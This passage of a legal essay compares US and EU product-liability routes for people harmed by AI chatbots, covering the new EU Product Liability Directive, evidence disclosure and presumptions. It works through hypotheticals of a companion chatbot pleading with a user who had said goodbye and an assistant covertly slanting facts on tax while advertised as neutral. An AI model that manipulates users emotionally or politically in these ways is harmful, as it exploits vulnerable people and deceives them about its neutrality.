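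In 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to help people harmed by AI. It withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Cheong and colleagues favoured the directive's presumption of causality, which would have covered only the link between a company's fault, such as neglecting a safety duty, and the AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output harmed her.

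The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not work there. The directive exempts free and open-source software only when nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Chatbots already on sale can come under the new rules if their makers substantially modify them, for example through an update.

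The directive covers death, personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its preamble describes such psychological damage as medically certified, affecting a person's general health and potentially requiring treatment. Depression could qualify, but ordinary guilt or loneliness would not. Purely financial losses are not enough for a claim, and compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

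Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

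American plaintiffs can already demand internal documents once their case survives a motion to dismiss, which is one reason the *Garcia* order was valuable even without a verdict. For many European victims, gaining access to such evidence will be a bigger change than the presumptions.

The EU has a similar dispute over ideas and design. In *Krone* (2021), a reader injured her foot after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A chatbot company could compare its answers to the newspaper's advice, while a victim would argue that the software that generated them was defective. The victim has the better argument when the chatbot's behaviour follows a pattern, because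 a pattern suggests a flaw in the system rather than one bad piece of advice.

### The companion example under both systems

In the United States, the woman in the companion example would have a weaker case than Garcia, because depression without physical injury is rarely enough for a product liability claim. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would probably fail in Florida because there was no physical contact.

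Her best claim may be for deceptive practices, if the chatbot said it was a real person or that it suffered without her. She could point to the 1,200 euros as actual damage. But Garcia alleged that her son was too young to understand that the character was not real, and an adult would find that harder to argue. She also could not withdraw from her contract as a minor, as Garcia sought to do for her son. The company would also argue that she had received the service she paid for.

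The company could invoke its users' right to receive the messages she complains about. She could answer that she had said goodbye and no longer wanted them. Her answer would be stronger if she had clearly told the company to stop the pleading, because *Rowan* protects a recipient who has given notice.

In the EU, she could rely on the new directive if the company had placed the app on the market, or substantially modified it, after 9 December 2026. Her diagnosis would help show recognised damage. She could ask for the logs and for any internal tests of how users respond to pleading. If the company had broken the AI Act's ban on manipulation, she could argue that the court should presume a defect because the ban is a mandatory safety rule, though no court has yet decided whether it is.

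The link to her depression would remain the main dispute. A court might presume it if research showed that depression typically follows such pressure, but the existing experiments do not show that. She would more likely argue that the system's complexity made proof excessively difficult and that the link was at least likely. Medical records showing that she was ill before she downloaded the app would weaken her case. If she won, she could recover her treatment costs and any earnings she lost through her illness. The 1,200 euros would probably count as a purely financial loss, so she would have to reclaim it under consumer law.

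### The opinion example under both systems

The users in the opinion example would lose under both systems, because American product liability law does not treat a change of opinion about tax as an injury and the European directive does not cover it as damage.

In the United States, the First Amendment would also give the provider a strong defence. Its assistant makes true statements about a political question, and courts protect such statements more than almost any others. The Baidu ruling suggests that selecting facts to favour one side is an editorial judgement, even when readers expect neutrality. The provider could still be liable for falsely advertising the assistant as neutral, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

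A law requiring the provider to disclose the slant would be more likely to be upheld than one prohibiting it, because American courts are more willing to let governments require factual, uncontroversial information about a product. The provider would reply that what counts as a slant on tax is itself politically controversial. A requirement to publish the instructions given to the assistant would be easier to defend, because officials would not have to decide whether its answers were balanced.
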